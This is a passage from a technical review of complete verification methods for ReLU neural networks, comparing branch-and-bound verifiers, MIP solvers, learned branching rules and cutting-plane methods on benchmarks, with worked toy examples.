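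Such a reanalysis would still use the original timings. Lu and Kumar caution that processor load affects these, and according to oval-group, they ran one method on all the properties before starting the next. If the machine was busier during one method's runs, that method would look slower on many properties. Alternating the methods property by property would have spread the effect more evenly between them. Uneven load probably does not explain a threefold difference on the easy set, but it could explain a difference of a few percentage points in timeout rates on the hard set.

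The Base results are also relevant to the conjecture about the branching score. In Wang and colleagues' later runs on 100 Base properties, BaBSR with linear programs took about 2.3 seconds per branch, or about 1,550 branches an hour. That is much closer to the figure for the full MNIST network than to the figure for the reduced one. If the score becomes less effective only after many thousands of splits, BaBSR should not fall behind MIP on Base within the time limit, and it didn't, measured by the number of properties solved. This supports the conjecture only weakly, since a slow MIP search would produce the same outcome.

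### The 2021 data and the larger networks

The later paper *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification* (2021), by Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar, evidently reports the same experiment. Its "harder" data set has the same 467 easy, 773 medium and 426 hard properties, and the times are almost identical to the earlier ones. It therefore confirms that the earlier figures were transcribed correctly but adds no independent evidence of a crossover.

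Jaeckle and colleagues also report geometric means, which average the logarithms of the times, so going from 10 to 20 seconds counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. BaBSR and MIPplanet have nearly equal geometric means on Base, although BaBSR has a clear lead in the ordinary mean. This is probably because MIPplanet's times are more spread out. It solves some properties very quickly and runs out of time on many others, and the geometric mean gives more weight to the quick solves and less to the timeouts. The ordinary mean matters more to a user with many properties to verify and a fixed total computing time.

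Reported BaBSR timeout rates conflict for Wide and Deep, the two larger CIFAR-10 networks. Wide has 6,244 ReLUs and Deep has 6,756, both more than the full MNIST network on which BaBSR led throughout. The December 2019 text of *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* lists no BaBSR timeouts on either network, while Jaeckle and colleagues report rates of 20.13% on Wide and 9.20% on Deep. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same runs, so it seems safer not to count the zeros in BaBSR's favour.

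Jaeckle and colleagues also compared the methods on smaller selections of 100 properties per network, where MIPplanet had a lower mean time than BaBSR on both Wide and Deep. This contradicts the idea that larger networks always favour BaBSR. It also fits poorly with the conjecture about the score, because BaBSR makes fewer splits when its linear programs are slower, so its estimates have fewer chances to be wrong.

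These results call for caution because MIPplanet also had the lower mean on the hard set for Base, yet solved fewer properties. If BaBSR's running times influenced which 100 properties went into each selection, the same bias could affect the results here. Even so, the total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of which method will be faster. MIPplanet times out on nearly every property on one network with 4,804 ReLUs but is competitive with BaBSR on two larger networks. The networks differ in their training, their images and the perturbation sizes tested, any of which can change how many ReLUs are unstable and how loose the first relaxation is.

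## Comparisons on small and synthetic networks

The two digit classifiers differ in several ways, so they can't show which difference favours BaBSR or MIPplanet. Bunel and colleagues also compared verifiers on four sets of smaller networks, with a limit of two hours per property. Two of the sets come from earlier work on avoiding collisions, and the researchers designed the other two to study how particular features of a network affect each method.

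| Data set | Properties | Inputs | Network | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | 500 | 6 | hidden layers of 40 and 19 units | trained |
| ACAS | 188 | 5 | six hidden layers of 50 units | trained |
| PCAMNIST | 27 | 5 to 784 | 2 to 7 layers of 10 to 100 units | trained |
| TwinStream | 81 | 5 to 25 | two identical copies, each with 2 to 5 layers of 5 to 25 units | random |

### Small margins on a small network

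The CollisionDetection network predicts whether two vehicles on given paths will collide. Its 500 properties come from a binary search for the largest region around a training example in which the prediction stays the same. The search converges on the point where the property becomes false, so some properties have tiny margins.

Most methods still solved every property within about 10 seconds, and MIPplanet, Planet and Reluplex were extremely fast. Planet and Reluplex are SMT-based verifiers, which combine a search over logical choices (here, the ReLU phases) with a check of the linear constraints. reluBaB was the slowest. It repeatedly tightens every bound, which wastes time when a quick search with loose bounds is enough.

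The tiny margins made this data set a better test of accuracy than of speed. MIP versions that stopped at any solution with an output of zero or less returned false counterexamples, because the large constants in the big-M encoding allowed some solutions with an output of zero that did not correspond to a real run of the network. MIPplanet avoided this because it stops only at a negative output.

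### Few tight subproblems or many loose ones

The ACAS networks give turning advice to help aircraft avoid collisions. On these networks, BaBSB, which splits the input whose halves have the best quickly computed bounds, solved 185 of the 188 properties (98.40%) within an hour. Reluplex, the best baseline, solved 79.26% in two hours, and BaBSB reached that share in about a hundredth of the time. MIPplanet was another baseline, so it solved at most 79.26%.

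Bunel and colleagues left BaBSR out of the ACAS comparison because it uses rough intermediate bounds, and linear programs can compute tight ones quickly on networks this small. The branch-and-bound version that outperformed MIP on ACAS was therefore not the one tested on the digit classifiers.

The time per subproblem, measured on 20 of the properties, reflects differences in how the methods work. The last column gives the same measurement in subproblems per hour.

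| Method | How it splits | Time per subproblem | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | input, chosen by quick bounds | 1.81 s | 2,000 |
| BaB | input with the widest range | 2.11 s | 1,700 |
| reluBaB | first unstable ReLU | 1.69 s | 2,100 |
| Reluplex | ReLU that it has repaired most often | 0.30 s | 12,000 |
| MIPplanet | ReLU chosen by Gurobi | 0.017 s | 212,000 |
| Planet | ReLU, in no particular order | 0.0015 s | 2,400,000 |

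MIPplanet processes about 106 subproblems in the time BaBSB takes for one. It can therefore search a tree nearly seven levels deeper in the same time, but on ACAS the extra depth was not enough. The three slow methods needed far fewer subproblems because they recompute all their intermediate bounds for each one.

Bunel and colleagues tested the value of this recomputation separately. They shrank the input region around the point where the output is lowest, and compared the lower bound from recomputing everything with the one from changing only the input limits. Recomputing gave much tighter bounds, and the difference was larger on a deep ACAS network than on the shallow collision-detection one. This makes sense, since loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next.

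Computing time per subproblem rises quickly with network size. Each unstable ReLU requires two linear programs, so an ACAS subproblem requires at most about 600. A subproblem on the reduced MNIST network could require up to 2,452, and might take minutes at 0.17 seconds per full-sized linear program. The approach that performed best on ACAS is therefore impractical on the digit classifiers, where reluBaB solved nothing.

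Some of the gap on ACAS has other causes. Reluplex and Planet use GLPK to solve their linear programs, which is probably slower than Gurobi, although this does not affect the comparison between BaBSB and MIPplanet. Differences in finding counterexamples also contributed, since Planet refuted none of the false properties while the new branch-and-bound methods found counterexamples very quickly.

A smaller tree does not always save time, even on ACAS. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, cut the input region along the surface where a chosen neuron changes phase, instead of halving one input's range. Their tool, DCut, needed fewer subproblems than the input-splitting verifier ReluVal in 93.53% of cases, but was faster in only 11.58%. On one property, DCut verified 64 subproblems where ReluVal verified 33,000. DCut solves linear programs to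 find the limits of each piece, while ReluVal only propagates bounds. DCut also finished in under 10 seconds in 90.62% of cases, so a smaller tree could often save little time.

The running example shows why halving input ranges can fail. For x and y between 0 and 1, the network computes x + ReLU(y − x), which equals the larger of x and y, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. After any number of halvings, one box still touches the corner (1, 1), and the ReLU is unstable in it. If that box is a square of side w, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 + w/2, which always exceeds 1. A single split along y = x finishes the proof, because the output is then y on one side and x on the other. The margin here is zero, which is the worst case. If the property allowed outputs up to 1.01, halving would succeed once the square's side was below 0.02.

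### Inputs or ReLUs?

On problems with only five inputs, BaBSB's success owed much more to how it chooses which input to split than to splitting inputs instead of ReLUs. BaB splits inputs and reluBaB splits ReLUs, but the two performed about equally well, both using simple rules and tight bounds. Replacing BaB's rule with BaBSB's cut the number of subproblems by a factor of ten.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same study, gives an indirect reason to split inputs. Each half of a split input box is still a box, as Wong and Kolter's quick bound requires, so a verifier can use that bound to compare splits. BaBSR later used the same bound to choose which ReLU to split. The ACAS comparisons don't include a method that combines BaBSR's choice of ReLU with reluBaB's tight bounds.

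Input splitting also works well with MIP. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) introduced Venus, which halves input ranges until further splitting no longer looks worthwhile, then gives each piece to Gurobi as a MIP. Venus solved 170 of 172 ACAS problems, while NSVerify, which uses a plain MIP encoding without input splitting, solved 6. This exaggerates the difference, because NSVerify used up the 24 hours allowed for the whole benchmark and, with up to an hour per problem, probably never started most of them. Still, Venus's result suggests that MIPplanet did badly on ACAS because it computed its bounds over the whole input region, rather than because MIP search is unsuited to these networks.

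The pattern reversed on image classifiers, which have far too many inputs to split. Botoeva and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 1,024 ReLUs and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2,048, and tried to verify 100 images on each. NSVerify solved 95 of the digit images and all 100 of the CIFAR-10 images. Neurify, a branch-and-bound verifier that chooses ReLUs by their gradients, solved 76 of the CIFAR-10 images and 65 of the digit images, and ran out of memory on the other 35 digit images. Plain MIP could therefore beat a specialised verifier on fully connected networks of this size, at least in 2020.

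### Changing one feature at a time

PCAMNIST varies the size of the network and the margin separately. The inputs are the leading principal components of a digit image (the directions in which these images vary most), and the network decides whether the digit is odd or even. The property compares the scores of the two classes with a chosen threshold, which sets the margin. The base case has 10 inputs, four layers of 25 units and a margin of 1,000. Every other problem changes one of these numbers.

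Properties were harder to verify when the network had more inputs or wider layers, or when the margin was close to zero. Bunel and colleagues also varied the depth, but they don't discuss its effect. MIPplanet's run times were irregular, and they suggest this could be because Gurobi uses different strategies for problems of different sizes.

As on the reduced MNIST network, BaBSR did best on the easy problems but worse than MIPplanet on the difficult ones. Linear programs are fast to solve on such small networks, so BaBSR can make many splits in two hours. This pattern fits the conjecture that BaBSR's branching score gets worse late in a search, but it would also fit if the MIP solver's choices improved as the search went on.

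With 27 problems, each one counts for almost four percentage points, so a few lucky runs could shift the curves considerably. Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a set. The set is effectively even smaller, because problems with different margins share a network and there are only about 15 networks.

### Twin networks

TwinStream tests what happens when neurons in the same layer are strongly correlated. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network, and both copies receive the same input. The output y is the first copy's result minus the second's, plus a constant m of 1, 10 or 100. The two results always cancel, so y equals m for every input and the property y > 0 is true with margin m.

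The triangle relaxation loses this cancellation because it allows twins to have different outputs for identical inputs, and these differences add up over the layers.

MIPplanet clearly did best on TwinStream. The input splitters, BaB and BaBSB, did worst, and BaBSR and reluBaB were the worst of the methods that split ReLUs. The largest of these networks has only 200 ReLUs, so slow linear programs can't explain why BaBSR lost. Reluplex reported several properties as false, although all 81 are true by construction.

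A small network shows what goes wrong with BaBSR's score. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the hidden neurons are h1 = h3 = h4 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x). The output is

y = h1 + h2 − 0.5h3 − 0.5h4 + 0.25.

This is the earlier three-neuron network with h3 split into two identical neurons. The true minimum is still 0.25, and the triangle relaxation still gives −0.25. Each of the two new neurons has a coefficient of −0.5 and a triangle of height 0.5 at z = 0, so its score is 0.25, while h1 and h2 score 0.

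If the verifier splits h3 and leaves the bounds of h4 at −1 and 1, the score is exactly right. The lower bound rises by 0.25 to 0 in both children, but each needs another split because the bound must be above zero. Fixing the sign of x also fixes the phase of h4, so a verifier that updates all the bounds raises the lower bound by 0.5 to 0.25 and finishes the proof.

| Split on h3 | Gain | Lower bound on y | Subproblems left |
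|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds of h4 unchanged | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| All bounds updated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The problem gets worse with more twins. Suppose 20 identical neurons share the weight of h3, each with a coefficient of −0.05. Without updates within the layer, each split on a twin raises the bound at x = 0 by only 0.025, and x = 0 is compatible with every combination of phases. The search therefore has to go 11 levels deep on every branch, which produces at least 2,048 leaves, whereas one split is enough with updates.

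BaBSR updates bounds only in later layers, so it misses this gain. The variant BaBSRL also uses linear programs to update one more layer, apparently the one that contains the split ReLU. In the example, this would show that h4 has a fixed phase. On TwinStream, BaBSRL did better than both BaBSR, whose bounds were too loose, and reluBaB, which took too long to update every layer. Bunel and colleagues expect BaBSRL to be a better choice than MIPplanet on large networks with correlated layers, but they did not test this.

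The reason MIPplanet did so well is less clear, since its encoding normally keeps the initial bounds too. On small networks those bounds come from linear programs, so they may have been tighter than BaBSR's from the start. Gurobi could also have detected during presolve that two neurons have identical inputs, or derived a cut linking their outputs. Running Gurobi with these features switched off would help show which of them matters.

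TwinStream also contains only true properties, so a method gains nothing from finding counterexamples quickly. This suits MIPplanet, whose late lead over BaBSR on the reduced MNIST network came on hard true properties.

Designed networks like these are useful because the right answer is known in advance and a failure has few possible causes, but they can't show how often those causes arise in practice. Bunel and colleagues drew the TwinStream weights at random and caution that such weights may not represent real uses. Training seldom produces exact copies of neurons. TwinStream shows that correlation can ruin BaBSR's score, but whether it does on ordinary classifiers depends on how strongly their neurons are correlated.

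### Dependencies in trained networks

Venus looks for such relations directly. Botoeva and colleagues define one unstable ReLU as dependent on another if fixing the other's phase also fixes its own. For example, if ReLU(x − 0.5) is active, ReLU(x) must be active too. If the binary variables δ1 and δ2 represent the phases of ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5), the constraint δ2 ≤ δ1, which is like those from conflict analysis, removes the impossible combination.

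Dependencies also exist between consecutive layers. Suppose two ReLUs output p, which lies between 0 and 1, and q, which lies between 0 and 2, and a ReLU in the next layer has the input q − p. This input ranges from −1 to 2, so the ReLU is unstable. If the neuron that produces p blocks, p is 0, so the input is at least 0 and the next ReLU must pass.

Venus searches for these relations while Gurobi is running, because more of them hold once branching has fixed some phases. It adds them to the MIP as cuts, each valid across the whole tree. The test for neurons in the same layer, as printed, uses strict inequalities, so it would miss pairs whose inputs always reach zero together. The search for dependencies takes time, and it worked best when Venus ran it only once in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities.

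Botoeva and colleagues measured the effect on their digit classifier by switching parts of Venus on and off. The times are means over the images that every version solved.

| Version | Images solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M encoding only | 98 | 38.2 s |
| With input splitting | 98 | 42.6 s |
| With Anderson and colleagues' cuts | 100 | 36.0 s |
| With dependency cuts | 98 | 25.8 s |
| With everything | 100 | 26.5 s |

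Dependency cuts reduced the mean time by about a third but did not solve any more images. Solving the two extra images required the tighter constraints on single neurons. Trained networks evidently contain enough dependencies to be worth using, but they made much less difference on this network than correlation did on TwinStream. The test covered only 100 images and one perturbation size.

Dependencies can also guide branching. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021) use them in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Dependency-Based Branching* to divide a property into subproblems whose MIP encodings need fewer 0-1 variables. They report a 145% performance gain over the best complete verifiers of the time on fully connected networks from the first verification competition. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*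 (2021), Venus by then combined this branching method with the cuts.

### Two copies of a trained network

Trained networks do come in pairs in one practical task, verifying global robustness. This property requires that any two similar inputs from a region produce similar outputs, so a verifier has to run two copies of the network side by side. If the two inputs were identical, this setup would be the same as TwinStream but with trained weights.

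In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split on the sign of the difference between twin neurons' inputs, instead of on the phase of either neuron. If this difference lies between −d and d, their initial relaxation allows the twins' outputs to differ by up to d/2 even when their inputs are equal. Once the sign is fixed, the relaxation allows only equal outputs for equal inputs.

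The method chooses which pair to split using a score adapted from BaBSR, and was compared with two rules that split single neurons. The table counts the properties that each approach proved after an initial relaxation had failed.

| Data set | Splitting differences | Splitting single neurons (better rule) |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 27 | 8 |
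| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 33 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23 | 31 |

When neurons come in closely related pairs, splitting on the phase of one neuron can be the wrong choice. This was the lesson of TwinStream, and the large advantage on ACAS supports it on trained weights. But fixing the sign of a difference does not fix the phase of either ReLU, so the method is incomplete and can fail to prove a true property however long it runs.

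CIFAR-10 is the exception because of the results at the smallest perturbations. When the two inputs could differ by only 1/256 per pixel, splitting differences proved 5 properties and splitting single neurons proved 16. At 3/256, splitting differences proved 8 and splitting single neurons proved 4. A small perturbation keeps d small, so there is little error between twins for the split to remove. Fukuda and colleagues add that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable ReLUs than the others, so each split on a difference gives only a small local improvement.

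## Experiments that change the branching rule or add cuts

MIPplanet's late lead on hard properties still has several possible explanations. Gurobi might choose better splits deep in the tree, tighten the bounds with cutting planes, or reuse information from failed branches. Researchers have since added each of these abilities to specialised verifiers. If one of these additions helps most on hard properties, it is a plausible source of the MIP solver's advantage there.

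### Learning to imitate strong branching

Strong branching bounds both children of every candidate, which takes far too long on networks of this size. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to predict strong branching's choices quickly. Its graph is the network under verification, with neurons as nodes and weights on the edges. It computes a list of numbers for each neuron from the neuron's own data and its neighbours' numbers. A neuron's data include its intermediate bounds, its bias, the height of its triangle and its values in the latest linear-programming solution. Information passes forward and then backward through the layers two times, and the verifier splits the unstable ReLU with the highest final score.

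The training target is the average improvement in the two children. If the parent's lower bound is −L and the children's bounds are b1 and b2, the improvement is

m = (min(b1, 0) + min(b2, 0) + 2L) / 2L.

For a parent at −1 with children at −0.4 and 0.3, this gives (−0.4 + 0 + 2)/2 = 0.8. A positive bound counts as zero because the search discards that child. Lu and Kumar also tried judging a split by only the worse child or only the better one, but the average worked best. This result supports the suspicion that BaBSR undervalues uneven splits by looking only at the smaller change.

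Producing one training example took about 200 seconds because the verifier had to try roughly 140 of about 1,300 unstable ReLUs. The 23,881 examples took about 55 days of processor time. The trained network takes 0.02 seconds per decision on Base, where solving one linear program takes about 1.1 seconds.

If the chosen split is weak (m below 0.2), the verifier also tries BaBSR's choice as a fail-safe and keeps the better of the two. Lu and Kumar added this because the children are much like their parent, so the network is likely to repeat a bad decision on both. On Base, BaBSR made 6.6% of the decisions on average, but 65% on one property.

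Only the choice of split differed from BaBSR, and the linear programs were the same. The branch counts below are means over properties that every method solved, while the times include timeouts.

| Base properties | BaBSR branches | Learned rule branches | BaBSR time | Learned rule time | BaBSR timeouts | Learned rule timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 579 | 286 | 545 s | 273 s | 0% | 0.2% |
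| Medium | 1,405 | 583 | 1,370 s | 592 s | 0% | 0.4% |
| Hard | 2,494 | 995 | 3,128 s | 1,577 s | 41.3% | 21.6% |

Another version keeps training during the search, using cases where BaBSR's choice turned out better. On the hard set, it reduced the number of branches to 814 and the timeout rate to 18.3%.

### Does BaBSR's score get worse with depth?

BaBSR needs 2.0 times as many branches as the learned rule on the easy set and 2.5 times as many on the hard set. This fits Bunel and colleagues' conjecture that BaBSR's score becomes less useful after many splits. But BaBSR's running time defines the sets, and the resulting bias could explain the whole increase in the ratio.

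The sorting can't account for the improvement itself, because it favours BaBSR on the easy set and the learned rule still halves the number of branches there. Across all three sets combined, the learned rule averages about 750 seconds and BaBSR 1,590.

Results on other networks are mixed. On the smallest of three digit-classification networks, BaBSR needed 2,659 branches and the learned rule saved 42% of them. On the larger two, BaBSR needed 400 and 212 branches, and the learned rule saved only 19% and 32%. This fits the conjecture, although Lu and Kumar trained the rule on the smallest network, which may have helped it there. On the CIFAR-10 networks Wide and Deep, the learned rule saved about half the branches even though BaBSR needed only 843 and 417. BaBSR's choices on those two networks are evidently poor well before the search gets deep.

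Lu and Kumar's network may need fewer branches than BaBSR partly because it uses values from the linear-programming solution, which BaBSR's score ignores. Lu and Kumar retrained the network without those values and tested it on 260 Base properties. On the hard properties, BaBSR averaged 1,931 branches, the reduced version 968 and the full version 773. The reduced version therefore achieved more than four fifths of the full reduction using bounds, weights and biases, which BaBSR's score also uses, so combining these better matters more than adding the linear-programming values.

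The learned branching rule's performance depends heavily on its training data. A version trained on CIFAR-10 did worse than BaBSR on all 20 digit properties that Lu and Kumar tested.

### Rules that look at the failure, or further ahead

Li and colleagues use a one-pass score like BaBSR's but measure the error at a different place. Bound propagation reduces the output to a linear function of the inputs. When it fails to prove a subproblem, the proof fails at the corner of the input box that minimises this function. They run the real network at that corner and measure, for each unstable ReLU, how far the upper line lies above the ReLU's true output. They multiply this gap by the size of the neuron's coefficient, and ignore neurons with positive coefficients because α-CROWN can already adjust their lower lines.

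Suppose neurons A and B have coefficients of −1 and no biases, and their inputs range from −4 to 12 for A and from −4 to 4 for B. BaBSR scores each neuron by its triangle's height at zero, which is 3 for A and 2 for B, so it splits A. If the inputs at the failing corner are 8 for A and 0 for B, the gaps there between the triangle's upper edge and the ReLU are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the new rule splits B.

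Replacing BaBSR's rule with this one inside α,β-CROWN, on the same graphics card, cut the mean number of branches from 1,699 to 8 on Deep and from 63,474 to 48,757 on Base. On Wide the mean rose from 33,533 to 52,884, although the new rule needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the properties. The increase comes from a few very large trees on the hardest properties.

Changing parts of the rule shows that it matters to measure the gap at the failing corner. On Wide, measuring it at the centre of the input box instead gave 79,847 branches, and using the triangle's height at zero gave 96,097. Also counting errors from the lower line was far worse, raising the mean from 578 branches to 43,855 on Base properties that both versions solved. A branching rule therefore has to suit the bounding method, and a score that works well with linear programs may be a poor choice for α-CROWN.

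FSB tries one split at a time. The lookahead branching of Davis and colleagues also tries a second split inside each child and credits the first split with part of the second one's gain. They use lookahead only for the first five rounds of the search, then switch to FSB. On the properties from six image classifiers that needed branching, this made α,β-CROWN 15% to 24% faster on average, but it solved only two more properties (413 instead of 411). Using lookahead for one round or for ten did not change the number solved. The first few splits evidently affect the total time, but improving them rarely solves a property that would otherwise time out.

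The lookahead rule saves time only on slow properties. In Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that succeeded Reluplex, it raised the time on one easy property from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. On a hard one, it cut the time from 538 to 66 seconds, including 7 seconds for the lookahead itself.

Davis and colleagues' largest gain is less certain. On the NAP benchmark, lookahead at the top five levels of the tree raised the number of properties that Marabou solved from 30 to 47. With four, six or eight levels, Marabou solved 36. A real effect of depth is unlikely to peak so sharply at five, so the typical gain is probably nearer 6 properties than 17.

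On NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, lookahead helped only because its trial splits also revealed the phases of some neurons. If a neuron has the same phase in both children of a trial split, it must have that phase in the parent too. With these deductions, Marabou averaged 115 seconds per solved property, compared with 127 for BaBSR's rule alone. Without them, lookahead's better-informed splits made the verifier slower, at 148 seconds.

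*Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards and penalties, to choose splits in Marabou on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The program first imitates existing rules and then practises on about 5% of the properties. The penalty for a split is the number of splits below it divided by the largest possible number, 2^k − 1 for k unstable ReLUs. With 60 unstable ReLUs, a million splits give a penalty of about one trillionth, so the penalty is large enough to learn from only near the bottom of the tree. This may be one reason training without imitation gave no improvement.

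All the rules in this comparison used the same first three splits. On 2,970 robustness properties, the learned rule timed out on 122 and BaBSR's rule on 176, with mean times of 328 and 377 seconds. The learned rule matched the best existing rule on easier properties and did better on harder ones. On the standard safety properties, it was 11% faster than BaBSR's rule but needed 8% more iterations of the solver's main loop, so its time saving there did not come from a shorter search.

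### Better branching against MIPplanet

The most direct test of the branching explanation uses the digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, the size at which MIPplanet had beaten BaBSR. Lu and Kumar ran all the methods on 100 properties.

| Method | Branches | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,659 | 878 s |
| Learned rule | 1,550 | 623 s |
| Learned rule, still training during the search | 1,363 | 547 s |
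| MIPplanet | not reported | 411 s |

The best learned rule closes about 70% of the gap in solving time between BaBSR and MIPplanet. It makes 49% fewer branches than BaBSR but takes 0.40 seconds per branch, compared with BaBSR's 0.33. At BaBSR's time per branch, it would nearly match MIPplanet, since 53% fewer branches would be enough to close the gap. Poor branching could therefore explain most of BaBSR's deficit on this network. However, the properties may exaggerate that deficit, because Lu and Kumar chose each epsilon by a search that pushed BaBSR towards its time limit.

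These results do not show that Gurobi itself branches well. On a sample of 120 Base properties, MIPplanet averaged 3,780 branches and BaBSR 1,421. On the Wide properties that MIPplanet failed to solve, its count ranged from 1 to 7,479, so in some runs it barely branched in two hours. Lu and Kumar suspect that Gurobi was generating cuts first, and they warn against comparing its counts with BaBSR's. Judging by the logs, though, MIPplanet seems to spend much of its effort on something other than splitting.

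### Moving a MIP solver's cuts to the GPU

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* introduces GCP-CROWN, which uses a MIP solver only to generate cuts and solves the problem with bound propagation on the GPU. This tests whether the cuts are useful without the rest of the MIP solver.

A cut can involve the inputs and outputs of neurons in any layer, as well as the 0-1 variables. Bound propagation handles it in the same way that β-CROWN handles a split. It gives the cut a multiplier β ≥ 0 and adds β times the cut to the output before the backward pass. In the three-neuron network, where y = h1 + h2 − h3 + 0.25, the cut h3 ≤ h1 means that h3 − h1 is never positive. Adding β(h3 − h1) can therefore only lower the expression:

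y ≥ (1 − β)h1 + h2 − (1 − β)h3 + 0.25.

Without the cut (β = 0), the best bound is −0.25. With β = 1, h1 and h3 cancel before the backward pass relaxes either, which leaves h2 + 0.25 ≥ 0.25 and proves the property. Gradient ascent finds good multipliers for many cuts and the slopes α at the same time.

Relying on a MIP solver for cuts is the weak point, because the MIP grows with the network. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that the solver may return no cuts before time runs out.

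### Cuts from solved subproblems

BICCOS, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, gets its cuts from the search itself. Whenever the verifier proves a subproblem, it has shown that no counterexample has that combination of phases. Let P be the set of ReLUs that the subproblem fixed as passing and B the set that it fixed as blocking. With δ = 1 for passing and 0 for blocking, the cut is

(sum of δ over P) − (sum of δ over B) ≤ |P| − 1.

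The left side reaches |P| only for the combination already proved, so the cut excludes only that combination. Unlike an ordinary cut, it may exclude real inputs, but the verifier has already proved the property for those inputs.

The three-neuron network shows why such a cut is useless at first. Suppose the search makes the wasted split on h1, then splits h3 in the child where h1 blocks. The subproblem where both neurons block has a bound of 0.25, so the search discards it and records the cut δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1. In the other child h1 passes, so δ1 = 1 and the cut already holds. It also holds in every other branch of the tree, because each differs from the discarded one on at least one split.

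BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the proof still works. Without the split on h1, blocking h3 still gives a relaxed output of |x| + 0.25, which is at least 0.25. The cut becomes δ3 ≥ 1, so h3 must pass in any counterexample. In the child where h1 passes, the cut forces h3 = x and raises the bound from −0.25 to x − x + 0.25 = 0.25, which completes the proof there without another split.

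In a tree this small, the extra check takes as much work as it saves. But if the search had made ten wasted splits before reaching h3, up to 1,024 subproblems would each have to split h3, and the one short cutting plane would make nearly all of those splits unnecessary.

BICCOS also grows several shallow trees before the main search. The trees split different neurons, so a cut from one can help in another even if the cut hasn't been shortened. The main search then explores shallow subproblems first because they give cuts with fewer variables.

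Zhou and colleagues compared β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, using FSB as the branching rule for all three and a time limit of 200 seconds. The table shows the percentage of images proved robust. The last column is the highest percentage possible given the known counterexamples.

| Network | β-CROWN, no cuts | GCP-CROWN, MIP cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
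| CIFAR, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| Mean of all seven networks | 51.4 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 59.3 |

β-CROWN leaves 7.9% of images undecided on average. MIP cuts reduce this to 5.5%, and BICCOS to 3.0%. These are by definition the properties that β-CROWN found hardest, and all three methods used the same branching rule, so branching can't be the whole explanation for performance on hard properties. How much of BICCOS's gain comes from its own cuts is less clear, because it also changes the search order and can use MIP cuts on smaller networks.

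Cuts slow verification of properties that can be proved without them. Adding MIP cuts raised the mean time on the MNIST network from 3.5 to 7.3 seconds and slightly reduced the number of images verified. BICCOS averaged 13.4 seconds on the same network, partly because its mean includes hard images that the other methods never finished.

MIP cuts made almost no difference on networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. On the 2024 CIFAR-100 benchmark, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, which uses these cuts, each proved 119 properties, while BICCOS proved 125. On TinyImageNet, β-CROWN proved 135, GCP-CROWN 134 and BICCOS 140. A general solver's cuts therefore help on smaller networks but hardly at all on larger ones, much as MIPplanet won on the small digit classifier and failed on the large one.

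The similarity does not prove that cuts gave MIPplanet its lead. The closest direct evidence is Anderson and colleagues' test on a different digit classifier, where Gurobi solved nothing without its default cuts. Running MIPplanet with and without cuts on the original 1,226-ReLU properties would show whether they did. If its late lead disappeared without cuts, the quality of BaBSR's score would matter much less than Bunel and colleagues supposed.

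### Constraints on several neurons

Multi-neuron constraints tighten the relaxation in a similar way, but the verifier derives them from the network's weights and bounds instead of from a search. Take h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the two triangle relaxations allow h1 and h2 to reach 1.5 each, or 3 together. Their sum never exceeds 2 in the real network, so a verifier can add the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2.

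*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* introduced MN-BaB, a verifier that uses multi-neuron constraints throughout the search. In the results that Zhou and colleagues collected, MN-BaB verified fewer images than β-CROWN on all four CIFAR networks with figures for both, even though its time limit was 600 seconds and β-CROWN's was 200. On CNN-A-Mix, MN-BaB verified 35.0% of images and β-CROWN 42.5%. The two programs differ in many other ways, so this isn't a clean test of the constraints, but it does show that tighter relaxations are not enough if each subproblem takes much longer to solve.

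Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint constraints for only a few neurons. They choose these neurons with existing branching rules, reasoning that a neuron worth splitting has too loose a relaxation on its own. On fully connected digit classifiers, their version of Marabou solved 49% more properties than the standard version and took 17% less time. Part of the gain may come from the adjustable single-neuron bounds it also uses for the rest of the network.

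### Learning from failed branches

A solved subproblem can also serve as a logical rule, called a conflict. The rule "h1 and h3 can't both block" means the same as the cut δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1, but the cut can tighten a relaxation while both variables are still fractional, whereas the rule has no effect until the search fixes one of the two phases.

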